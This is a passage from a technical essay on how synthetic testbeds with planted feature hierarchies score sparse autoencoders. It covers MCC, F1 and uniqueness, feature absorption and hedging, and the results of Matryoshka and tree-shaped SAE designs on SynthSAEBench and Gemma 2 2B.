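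$$\text{F1} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{2P_jR_j}{P_j+R_j}$$

MCC and uniqueness depend only on directions. F1 also depends on when latents fire, and directions are used to match each latent to the feature it should have detected.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) treats two dictionaries as equivalent only if one can be turned into the other by reordering the latents and rescaling or flipping their directions, and MCC reflects this view. The tree and the kinds are not equivalent in this sense, because getting from one to the other requires adding directions together.

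Some researchers compute MCC from correlations between strengths instead of similarities between directions. This version also has problems with families of features. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows, in an example with three factors, that the score for the same recovery error changes with the correlation between the true factors. If half of one factor leaks into another, its formula gives 0.93 when the two are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.8. In the animal example, the parent's strength never changes, so its correlation with anything is undefined.

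### The animal example under two answer keys

Suppose one builder plants the tree, with $p$ and the four $c_i$, and another plants the four kinds $k_i$, and the data are identical. The following table gives the scores for the dictionaries from the previous section, again worked out by hand. The "second tree" is the other set of five perpendicular directions that reconstructs every animal exactly, and the "average animal" is the single latent along $m$.

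| Planted | Dictionary | Squared length kept | MCC | F1 | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Tree | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tree | Second tree | 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tree | Kinds | 100% | 0.71 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.25 to 1.00 |
| Tree | Average animal | 62.5% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kinds | Kinds | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kinds | Tree | 100% | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kinds | Average animal | 62.5% | 0.79 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

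The exact kinds dictionary gets an MCC of 0.71 when the builder planted the tree, and the score is the same with the two swapped. Every whole animal has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with the parent and with its own child, so every pair in the matching contributes 0.71. Both dictionaries capture everything in the data, and the score falls 0.29 short of 1 only because the SAE's features differ from the ones the builder planted.

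The average animal does better under both lists, although it can't tell a dog from a cow. With the tree planted, the smaller dictionary has one member, so MCC is the similarity of a single pair, $m$ and $p$:

$$\frac{m\cdot p}{\lVert m\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25}} \approx 0.89$$

The four children have no partner and drop out of the average. With the kinds planted, the single pair has a similarity of 0.79.

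Dividing by the number of planted features instead would lower the two scores to 0.18 and 0.20, well below those of the exact dictionaries. But then no SAE with 4,096 latents could score above 0.25 on SynthSAEBench-16k, however good its latents were. An SAE can also have more latents than there are planted features. A nine-latent dictionary containing both the tree and the kinds would get an MCC of 1.00 from both builders.

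A score can also use the most similar latent for each planted feature, allow latents to be reused, and average over the features. With the tree planted, the average animal then scores 0.36 and the kinds still score 0.71. With the kinds planted, the average animal still scores 0.79, which is still higher than the exact tree. Korznikov and colleagues scored SAEs on SynthSAEBench by mean maximum cosine similarity, which also does not require one-to-one matching, and ranked the designs very differently from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The two groups also used different training settings, so the score may not be the only reason for the difference.

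In the second tree, perhaps the oddest case, the parent latent fires on every animal and each child latent fires on exactly one kind, as the first builder intended. F1 is therefore perfect, but MCC is only 0.60, lower than for the kinds, because the directions differ in a way that has no effect on any input.

A milder version of this gap appears in SynthSAEBench. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a 2026 blog post by Chanin, describes an SAE, developed largely by an AI agent, with an F1 of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.84. A reader asked whether it was odd for latents to fire at the right times while pointing in somewhat wrong directions. Chanin replied that he had also trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true strengths of the planted features, which amounts to having a perfect encoder, and that it reached an MCC of only about 0.87.

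Part of that ceiling comes from the level where the list is cut off. In the 106 incomplete trees, 1,696 grandchildren have latents of their own, but their children do not. The decoder reconstructs the data best if it adds an average of the missing children to each of these latents, just as $m$ adds an average of the four kinds to $p$. By the same arithmetic, such a latent has a similarity of about 0.9 with the planted direction. So for two fifths of the latents, the direction that reconstructs best is not the planted one, even when the latent fires perfectly. This effect accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between 0.87 and 1.

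### Which feature a merged latent matches

The wide ranges for the kinds dictionary in the table come from a tie. A whole dog is equally similar to "animal" and to "dog". If the scorer matches it with "dog", the latent fires exactly when it should and gets an F1 of 1.00. If the scorer matches it with "animal", precision is still 1, because every dog is an animal, but recall is only 0.25:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

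Uniqueness depends on the same tie. It is 1.00 if all four latents match their own children and 0.25 if they all match the parent. A rounding error in the last decimal place can therefore determine whether an exact dictionary gets the best possible F1 or one of the worst in the table.

In SynthSAEBench-16k, parents are slightly stronger than their children on average, because they are more common and average strength falls with rank. A merged latent that weights the two features by their average strengths is therefore slightly more similar to the parent. At the bottom of a typical tree, it has a similarity of 0.73 with the parent and 0.68 with the child, so it matches the parent and gets an F1 of about 0.4.

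Near the roots, the difference is much smaller, about 0.708 against 0.706, and the spread of the child's strength also matters. Squared error gives more weight to strong inputs, so a child whose strength varies a lot pulls the best merged direction back towards itself. This reverses the order for more than half of the pairs of root and child, but almost never at the bottom level. Two merged latents that describe their inputs equally well can get F1 scores of 0.4 and 1.0 because they sit at different heights in a tree.

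The penalty can be harsher for longer chains. A latent for a complete chain of four features fires on about one in 64 of the root's occurrences. It would get an F1 of 1.00 if matched to the great-grandchild, but about 0.03 if matched to the root.

How often this happens in trained SAEs is less clear. If most siblings were fully merged with their parents and matched them, uniqueness would be low, but three of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested have a uniqueness above 0.98 at an L0 of 25. This makes wholesale merging unlikely in those three. It doesn't rule out partial merging. A child latent that takes on a share *δ* of its parent has the direction $c + \delta p$, and its similarities with the two are

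$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} \ \text{ for the child} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} \ \text{ for the parent}$$

The latent matches the child for any *δ* below 1. At *δ* = 0.8, its similarity with the child is only 0.78, but its F1 and its effect on uniqueness are the same as a perfect latent's. Uniqueness can therefore be high despite a good deal of absorption. The absorption lowers MCC and the F1 of the parent's own latent, which misses the cases absorbed by the child.

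### Split latents

Uniqueness falls when several latents share a planted feature, so it can indicate splitting. However, it can't distinguish an arbitrary split from one that follows a real difference in the data.

Uniqueness and F1 can be the same for an SAE that divides one feature at random and an SAE that finds every planted breed. Suppose a builder plants only "dog", and an SAE returns three latents with the same direction that fire on different thirds of the dogs. All three match "dog", so uniqueness is 0.33. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so F1 is 0.50. Now suppose the builder plants "dog" and three equally common breeds, and the SAE returns one latent for all poodles, one for all huskies and one for all beagles. If these latents match "dog", which is likely because the parent feature is slightly stronger, uniqueness and F1 are again 0.33 and 0.50.

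MCC gives the two cases different scores, but it can rank them in the wrong order. With "dog" as the only planted feature, the arbitrary split has one pair with a similarity of 1, so its MCC is 1.00, while the whole breeds get 0.71. Surplus latents don't lower MCC, which also helped the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained with twice as many latents as planted features.

The order changes when the SAE is narrower than the list of planted features, as it is in SynthSAEBench-16k, because every latent must then be matched to a feature. Only one of the three identical latents can be matched to "dog", and the other two are matched to unrelated features with similarities of about 0.15. The average for the three falls to about 0.43, while the whole breeds still score 0.71. At the recommended width, MCC therefore penalises duplicates, but the valid split still scores almost a third below the maximum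 because each breed includes the dog.

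## Nested dictionaries and the testbeds that favour them

In data like SynthSAEBench-16k, an ordinary SAE can use fewer latents by merging a parent feature with its child, with almost no penalty. A Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, has a different loss that heavily penalizes such merging. Bussmann and colleagues proposed the design so that a large dictionary could keep its broad latents. On testbeds with known features, it has ranked anywhere from first to last, probably in part because only some testbeds have planted hierarchies.

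### A separate reconstruction for every prefix

An ordinary SAE reconstructs each input once, with its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct the input from several shorter prefixes of the dictionary. A prefix of length $m$ is the first $m$ latents in a fixed order. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \le m} z_j w_j$$

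plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. Designs that penalise the latents' strengths add that penalty for every prefix. The encoder runs only once, and each prefix uses whichever of its own latents fired.

The family of SAEs in the absorption proof by Chanin and colleagues shows what this changes. In that family, the child's latent takes over a share *δ* of the parent, which lowers an ordinary SAE's penalty at no cost to its reconstruction. Now suppose there are two prefixes, one with only the parent's latent and one with both latents. The shorter prefix can't represent the child, which costs an error of 1, and nothing supplies the missing part of the parent, which costs another *δ*². Adding up the errors and penalties of both prefixes gives

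$$1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(3 - 2\delta)$$

This is smallest when *δ* equals *λ*. With *λ* = 0.1, the parent's latent loses a tenth of its strength instead of all of it.

BatchTopK has no penalty on strength, so absorption lowers the loss only by freeing a latent to reconstruct something else. In a Matryoshka SAE, full absorption of a parent with strength 1 also adds 1 to the error of every prefix that contains the parent's latent but not the child's. The total added error therefore grows with the number of prefixes that end between the two latents. If no prefix ends there, every prefix contains both latents or neither, and absorption lowers the loss as much as it does in an ordinary SAE.

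The nested loss also breaks the tie between the tree and the kinds in the animal example. Suppose that one prefix contains a single latent and the other contains the whole dictionary. Each input has a squared length of 2, and hand calculation gives these average errors:

| Dictionary | First latent | Error of the first latent alone | Error of the whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds | A whole dog, firing only on dogs | 1.50 | 0 |
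| Planted tree | $p$ | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tree around the average animal | $m$ | 0.75 | 0 |

The best of the three has one latent for the average animal and others for how each kind differs from that average. It has the same shape as the planted tree but different directions, and its MCC against the tree is 0.87. Its first latent mixes the parent with a little of each child. This is an example of feature hedging, where a dictionary mixes correlated features when it has too few latents to separate them.

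*HiPACE* gives a heuristic argument that nested training can disadvantage narrower latents. In its comparison, a single parent latent is better than separate latents for two children once the penalty *λ* exceeds 2*α*², where *α* is the size of each child's distinctive part. If nested training has already fixed a latent along the parent direction, a latent for that distinctive part is worth adding only while *λ* is below *α*², so the SAE loses the detail at half the penalty. The argument applies only if the smallest prefix contains a latent along the parent direction.

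The user has to choose the prefixes. Bussmann and colleagues tried fixed lengths and lengths drawn at random for each training batch. The two gave similar results on Gemma 2 2B, though random lengths did slightly worse on two of the SAEBench tests. The number of prefixes made more difference. Absorption was higher with three prefixes than with five, and slightly lower with ten. This fits the argument above, since more prefixes separate more parents from their children. But the SAEs with ten prefixes preserved the language model's predictions much less well, and their latents were harder to interpret.

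### Results on Gemma 2 2B

For their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. They compared the results with SAEs of other designs trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the first-letter task and the reconstruction figures came out as follows:

| Measurement | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
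|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The loss of two percentage points fits the idea that absorption helps an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of active latents. Matryoshka SAEs also did better than the other designs on two tests of whether researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others. Training them took about 50% longer.

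In a separate run of a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, the first 2,304 (6%) accounted for 22 of the 32 latents active on an average input. Its latents also overlapped less than those of a BatchTopK SAE. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

The absorption result is strong, but first letters may suit this design well. A latent for "starts with S" fires often, so training probably places it among the first 2,048 latents. Latents for single words such as "short" fire rarely and probably come much later, so several prefixes contain the first-letter latent but not the word latents. A parent and child that both fire often could both be among the first 2,048, where the nested loss would not protect the parent from absorption. The first-letter task has few such pairs.

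Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, independently developed the same design and found a less favourable trade-off. They trained on layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B with prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. Their Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE when both were cut to the same shorter prefix, even after they sorted the TopK SAE's latents by importance. But the Matryoshka SAE's latents were less interpretable, in that a language model predicted their activations from written descriptions less accurately than it did for the TopK SAE's latents.

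Within the Matryoshka SAE, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose from 0.57 in the outermost part of the dictionary to 0.74 in the innermost. Bussmann and colleagues had found that Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents were about equally interpretable. The two experiments differ in layer, amount of training, type of SAE and length of the shortest prefix. Peter and Søgaard's shortest prefix had 16,384 latents, eight times as many as Bussmann and colleagues', so many parents and children could share a group.

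### The tree in 20 dimensions

Bussmann and colleagues also built a small testbed to show that the design prevents absorption. They planted a tree of 20 features in a 20-dimensional space, so the features' directions did not need to overlap. A child feature could be present only if its parent was, and some siblings were mutually exclusive. They then trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents.

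On this testbed, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the planted directions with only slight mixing, and its parent latents fired regardless of which children were present. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when a child fired, and the decoder directions of parents and children overlapped.

The setup helped the Matryoshka SAE because its training used ten random prefixes per batch, with only 20 possible lengths. Over 40,000 steps, some prefix must have ended between the latents for almost every parent and child, wherever those latents were.

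Training also adjusted the sparsity penalty to reach an L0 of 1.2338, the true average number of planted features present. Bussmann and colleagues list this adjustment among the components specific to the Matryoshka SAE. Absorption lowers L0, so the adjustment would weaken the penalty that favours absorption. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since even a weak penalty favours absorption in an ordinary SAE. But the comparison changes both the nesting and the penalty adjustment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of nesting. The adjustment also relies on a known target L0, which language models don't provide because they have no planted features.

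### SynthSAEBench and the spacing of the prefixes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs on SynthSAEBench-16k at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. They had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on MCC and F1.

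Even the best SAEs score well below linear classifiers trained on the correct labels, which reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A single direction is therefore enough to detect nearly all of these features, but the SAEs had to find the directions without labels.

The prefixes in this experiment had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the levels of the planted trees have 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not comment on the resemblance. It may well be a coincidence, since powers of two are a common choice for such settings. Its effect follows from a hand calculation. Suppose that the SAE learns the 4,096 most common features and orders them from most to least common, as the nested loss encourages. The prefixes then divide the planted features like this:

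| Latents | Planted features |
|---|---|
| 1–128 | All 128 roots |
| 129–512 | 384 children |
| 513–2,048 | 128 children and 1,408 grandchildren |
| 2,049–4,096 | 640 grandchildren and 1,408 great-grandchildren |

No group contains both a parent and its child. If the builders number the families within a level in the same order as their parents, the children of feature *n* have the numbers 4*n* + 125 to 4*n* + 128. A child is therefore more than four times as far down the list as its parent, while each prefix is at most four times as long as the one before. The nested loss therefore protects the parent from the child in all 3,968 parent-and-child pairs among these features. A user who trains a Matryoshka SAE on a language model has no such list to guide the choice of prefixes.

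A further experiment partly answers this concern. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a deeper version with 128 roots, two children per parent and six levels below the roots, and Matryoshka SAEs again had the best MCC and F1. The level sizes are 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, which still include all four prefix lengths, but the match is looser than before. If the prefixes stayed the same, 1,024 of the 3,968 pairs would share a group, so the nested loss would leave about a quarter of the pairs unprotected. The Matryoshka SAEs' lead therefore doesn't depend on a perfect fit. A stricter test would use a first prefix of about 1,000 latents, which would put the roots and their children in one group.

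Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the correlations between features, how often features were present and how much their strengths varied. Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their lead, but all of these versions still contain the trees. The exception was high variation in strengths, where SAEs with the standard loss had the best MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why, but one possible reason is that a single latent for parent and child fits badly when the ratio of their strengths keeps changing. SAEs with the standard loss would then gain less from merging the two, leaving less merging for the nested loss to prevent.

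### Flat data and the success of TopK

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions that form no trees, and each feature is present independently of the others. In the simpler of their two versions, every feature is present on 0.625% of inputs. The SAEs' dictionary size and target L0 matched the planted data.

In this version, Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK did no better, matching only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, also failed, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

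Nesting can't be the main cause of this failure, because two designs without it also failed, but it probably doesn't help. When all features are equally common and unrelated, none is more general than another, so there is no good reason for any to come first. A short prefix can lower its error by mixing several features in each latent, which moves the SAE away from the planted features. In the version with unequal frequencies, Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more of the moderately common features than the other weak designs, but missed some of the most common ones.

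The success of TopK is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit of 20 latents on every input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. BatchTopK, by contrast, can use 30 latents on one input and 10 on another. But the number of planted features also varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a flexible limit should fit these data at least as well. Their explanation therefore concerns how training proceeds rather than which solution is best, and they did not test it separately.

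Korznikov and colleagues also call the advantage of TopK an artefact of the simplified data. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored about as well as fully trained ones, as was also true of other SAE designs. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because they argue elsewhere in the paper that one can't tell from these scores whether an SAE has found the right features.

### Opposite rankings on the same data

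Korznikov and colleagues then ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, where the planted trees should have favoured the Matryoshka SAE. It came last. They scored the designs by mean maximum cosine similarity, with these results:

| Design | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK in their comparison, so the two rankings share only three designs. Of those three, Matryoshka comes first in one ranking and last in the other. Planting hierarchies in a testbed is therefore not enough to put the nested design ahead.

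Dictionary size may be part of the reason. If the score is an average over all 16,384 planted features, an SAE with the recommended 4,096 latents cannot reach 0.825. Even if each latent were an equal mixture of four features, the average would be only about 0.5. In that case, Korznikov and colleagues must have trained much wider SAEs, whose prefixes probably did not match the levels of the trees. If the score is instead an average over latents, it doesn't measure how many planted features each SAE missed.

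Dead latents, which stop firing during training, are another possible cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that they were especially common in Matryoshka SAEs at a low L0. The usual remedy trains dead latents to reconstruct what the whole SAE has missed. This is a poor signal for dead latents in a short prefix, because the prefix alone misses much more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore used a separate correction for each prefix, which reduced the number of dead latents and improved the scores, most of all at a low L0. A group that used the usual remedy would get a weaker Matryoshka SAE. This would explain the result at an L0 of 20 better than the result at 100, where the gap to BatchTopK is wider.

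### Chess and Othello

Models trained only on chess or Othello games offer a test without generated vectors. Bussmann and colleagues used such models to compare Matryoshka SAEs with four other designs. They used two scores from earlier work, which measure how well a researcher can reconstruct the board from the latents and how well single latents match predefined board features. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the others up to an L0 of 150 and slightly worse above it.

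Bussmann and colleagues attribute the decline to the size of the chess model. Its activation vectors have only 512 entries, so 150 active latents is a lot by comparison. They consider results on Gemma 2 2B more relevant, which is reasonable for users of language models. But their explanation covers only the decline at high L0, not the lack of an advantage below 150.

The list's level of detail may explain that. Many natural board features concern a single square, such as whether it holds a knight. A nested dictionary mainly helps to preserve broad latents, so a list of narrow facts gives it little advantage. If the list also included features such as "any piece on this square" alongside "a knight on this square", the nested design might do better.

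### Separating hierarchy from the other differences

The testbeds differ in much more than whether the builder planted trees:

| Testbed | Planted hierarchy | Features and dimensions | Result for Matryoshka SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Bussmann and colleagues | One tree | 20 in 20 | Recovers the tree, while an ordinary SAE absorbs the parents |
| SynthSAEBench, run by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 128 trees | 16,384 in 768 | First of five on MCC and F1 |
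| SynthSAEBench, run by Korznikov and colleagues | 128 trees | 16,384 in 768 | Last of four |
| Flat data of Korznikov and colleagues | None | 3,200 in 100 | Recovers few features, like two other designs |
| Chess and Othello models | Not planted | Unknown number, 512 in the chess model | No advantage |

The most obvious other difference is superposition. A feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour averages about 0.36 in the flat data and 0.15 in SynthSAEBench-16k, according to a formula from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso for how close random directions come to one another.

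The number of features present at once also matters. When a researcher reads off one feature by taking the inner product of the activation with its direction, the other features can add random interference. The standard deviation of this interference is about 45% of a typical feature's strength in the flat data and about 21% in SynthSAEBench-16k, and there may be no interference in the tree of 20 features. The flat data, whatever their granularity, are therefore harder for any SAE with a simple encoder, so comparing the two testbeds can't show how much the trees matter.

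A fair comparison would change only the hierarchy, and the testbed in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* comes close to this. It plants 256 features in 64 dimensions and groups them into 128 pairs. The number of parent-child pairs can be set anywhere from none to all 128, while the feature directions stay fixed.

That testbed would need two changes before it could settle the question for Matryoshka SAEs. It would need corrected frequencies, because turning an independent feature into a child also makes it 32 times rarer. It would also need more dimensions for the features, because their directions overlap about as much as in the flat data, and ordinary SAEs recovered hardly any of them. If the Matryoshka SAEs' lead over BatchTopK then grew with the share of planted families, hierarchy would be the cause. If they led on flat data too, their success on SynthSAEBench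 would have to come from something else, such as a preference for common features.

A testbed that favours nested SAEs isn't necessarily flawed. If language models do represent "animal" and "dog" as separate features, a testbed should reward a design that finds both. The absorption results on Gemma 2 2B also favour nested SAEs, and they don't depend on planted trees. But the size of the nested SAE's lead on SynthSAEBench depends on several choices that have no known counterpart in a language model, including four children per parent and prefixes that separate every parent from its children.

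### Newer nested and tree-shaped designs

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't specify which are parents of which others. Some newer designs build these parent-child relationships into the dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE with a small top level for general concepts and a separate small SAE for the details of each concept. Only a few of these smaller SAEs are active on any given input.

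The design follows earlier findings that language models represent a category such as "dog" with one direction for whether something is a dog, and a small subspace in which each breed is a corner of a geometric shape. The families in SynthSAEBench have much the same geometry, because four exclusive children at nearly right angles are the corners of a tetrahedron. A good score on SynthSAEBench would therefore show that the design works when features have this geometry, but not whether features in language models have it.

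*Tree SAE* assigns each latent below the top level to a parent. A child latent can fire only if its parent fires, so it can't suppress the parent completely. The loss is similar to the Matryoshka loss, with one reconstruction for the top level, one for the top two levels, and so on. During training, the method moves dead child latents to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

The paper argues that earlier work identified families too loosely. Researchers often call one latent the parent of another if it fires almost whenever the other does. A latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens easily passes this test for many unrelated latents. In another case, a latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" appeared to have a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent fired weakly on those words. *Tree SAE* therefore adds a condition on directions. It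 trains a linear probe to detect when the child latent fires, and requires both decoder directions to be similar to the probe's direction:

$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}})$$

Here $d^*$ is the probe's direction, and the other two are the decoder directions. A parent that fires at the right times but contributes nothing to the child's meaning gets a low score.

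Its evaluation uses language model activations. Tree SAEs found substantially more valid families than Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs did, and matched or beat existing designs on absorption, splitting and reconstruction. Tree SAEs have an advantage on the count of valid families because it uses the same two conditions that their design enforces during training. The absorption and splitting results are therefore more independent evidence.

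In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) keep the nested loss and try to make the broadest latents reproducible. They train a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B and estimate how much each latent in the smallest prefix affects the model's next-token predictions. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total effect, freeze their encoder directions, and retrain everything else from scratch. After seven rounds, 197 latents were in both of the last two selections.

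These latents kept firing when the researchers trained new SAEs around them, whereas a random set of the same size almost stopped firing. The new SAEs did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests, including absorption, but their latents were much harder to interpret at the lowest L0 values. The method selects these latents using the language model's predictions, which a testbed of generated vectors doesn't have. To test the method on planted features, a builder would also have to plant a task that depends on some of them, and decide whether that task uses "animal", "dog" or both.

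## Whether a coarser or finer answer is an alternative or an error

A critic could argue that testbeds with planted features are unfair, in four steps:

1. The data have exact or nearly exact descriptions at several levels of detail.
2. For the purpose at hand, some of these descriptions are as good as the planted one.
3. The score gives full marks only to the planted one.
4. A low score therefore need not show that a method is bad.

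The claim about scores is the easiest to check and needs a correction. When the builder planted the tree, MCC does penalize the exact kinds dictionary, but the single latent for the average animal scores higher. The scores are therefore too low for some exact answers and too high for some inexact ones. The other steps depend on what kind of coarse or fine answer the SAE returns and what the user wants it for.

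### Coarse latents as mixtures

If an SAE merges a parent with each of its children, several descriptions can fit the data exactly. A coarse latent always loses some detail, and what remains may not be a clean concept. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs that are too narrow to give every feature its own latent. These SAEs mix correlated features together, when ideally they would represent some features cleanly and ignore the rest.

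A case with two features shows why. Let $p$ ("animal") and $c$ ("dog") be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose 30% of inputs represent an animal of no particular kind and equal $p$, another 10% represent a dog and equal $p + c$, and the rest are zero. The SAE has only one latent.

If the latent points along $p$, it reconstructs the unspecified animals perfectly but misses all of $c$ on the dogs. Now tilt it towards $c$ by a small angle *θ*. The error on unspecified animals grows only with the square of the angle, while the error on dogs falls in proportion to the angle. Some tilt therefore always pays. The average error is

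$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This is smallest when tan 2*θ* = 2/3, an angle of about 17 degrees.

| Direction of the latent | Error on an unspecified animal | Error on a dog | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| $0.96\,p + 0.29\,c$ | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| A whole dog, $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |

The probabilities come from *Feature Hedging* and the errors from hand calculation. Trained SAEs behave much as the calculation predicts. In a version where 20% of the parent's occurrences included the child, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, and the same formula gives a ratio of 0.24.

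The tilted latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the clean one, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, and the tilted latent is still a perfect detector of animals. Only its direction is wrong, so a researcher who used it to steer a model towards animals would also steer it towards dogs.

The damage is worse when neither feature implies the other. Suppose "dog" is present on 25% of inputs, and "leash" is present on 20% of the inputs with a dog and 10% of those without. The best single latent is mostly "dog" with some "leash" mixed in. If it fires on every input with a dog or a leash, 23% of its firings are on inputs without a dog. Chanin and colleagues found this mixing in an SAE trained with a weak sparsity penalty. A stronger penalty prevented it, since the mixed latent fires more often than a clean one. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative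 component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

A narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging. Shrinking the dictionary to keep its broad latents from missing cases they should fire on therefore mixes more of other features into those latents.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both the enlarged SAE and the original on the same text. If an old latent had been hedging, the new latents should take over its foreign components, which would change its direction. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but still above zero at 65,536.

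In one case they added a single latent, which fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this component fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. It had apparently represented "rel" with some "style sheet" mixed in, like an "animal" latent that contains some "dog".

Other coarse latents don't correspond to any category. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a 4,096-latent SAE that fired on several loosely related topics. A question about the robots in the Transformers films activated it. In a 131,072-latent SAE, the same question activated a latent for the Transformers franchise but none of the latents for the other topics. The small SAE had combined these topics in one latent, so calling that latent a coarser description of them would be misleading.

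The critic's claim that there can be several good descriptions holds best for families of features, because a hedged latent for a family still fires on the right inputs. When features merely occur together, a hedged latent often doesn't.

### Why nesting doesn't remove the problem

Nesting in a Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging. The first prefix has to reconstruct the input with few latents, so it behaves like a narrow SAE. The design assumes that a narrow SAE will find clean parent features for the rest of the dictionary to build on, which an online comment by Chanin identifies as a mistake.

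Hedging adds some of each child to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel by multiplying the loss of the shorter prefix by a constant *β*. In a toy example with one parent and three children, each present in 15% of the parent's occurrences, *β* = 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. When they changed the children's rates to 2%, 20% and 50%, the best single value was about 0.17, which left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest.

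On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each prefix a fixed fraction of the next longer prefix's weight. SAEs with a fraction of about 0.75 did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on probing, splitting and one measure of how well the SAE separates concepts. The last result is weak support because it uses one of the two SAEBench measurements that Chanin later advised against.

### What a wrong L0 does

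An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each also included part of that shared feature, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlations were negative, those latents included a negative component of it instead.

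The same researchers then planted 50 features with a true L0 of 11, and an SAE with the correct L0 again recovered them. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE mixed correlated features but had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the planted dictionary under the same limit. A training method that found the planted features would therefore look worse on the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many others were correct.

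This weakens the critic's argument where it relies on reconstruction. The mixed dictionary fits better at an L0 of 5 because mixing features compensates for the incorrect limit. The mixing disappears once the limit is correct, so the mixed dictionary doesn't describe the data at another level of detail.

Some of the strange latents in public SAEs may have the same cause. On Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, *Sparse but Wrong* found that simple classifiers trained on the latents worked best at an L0 around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But there may be no single correct L0 for a whole dictionary, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to get cleaner while others became more mixed.

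### Latents with holes

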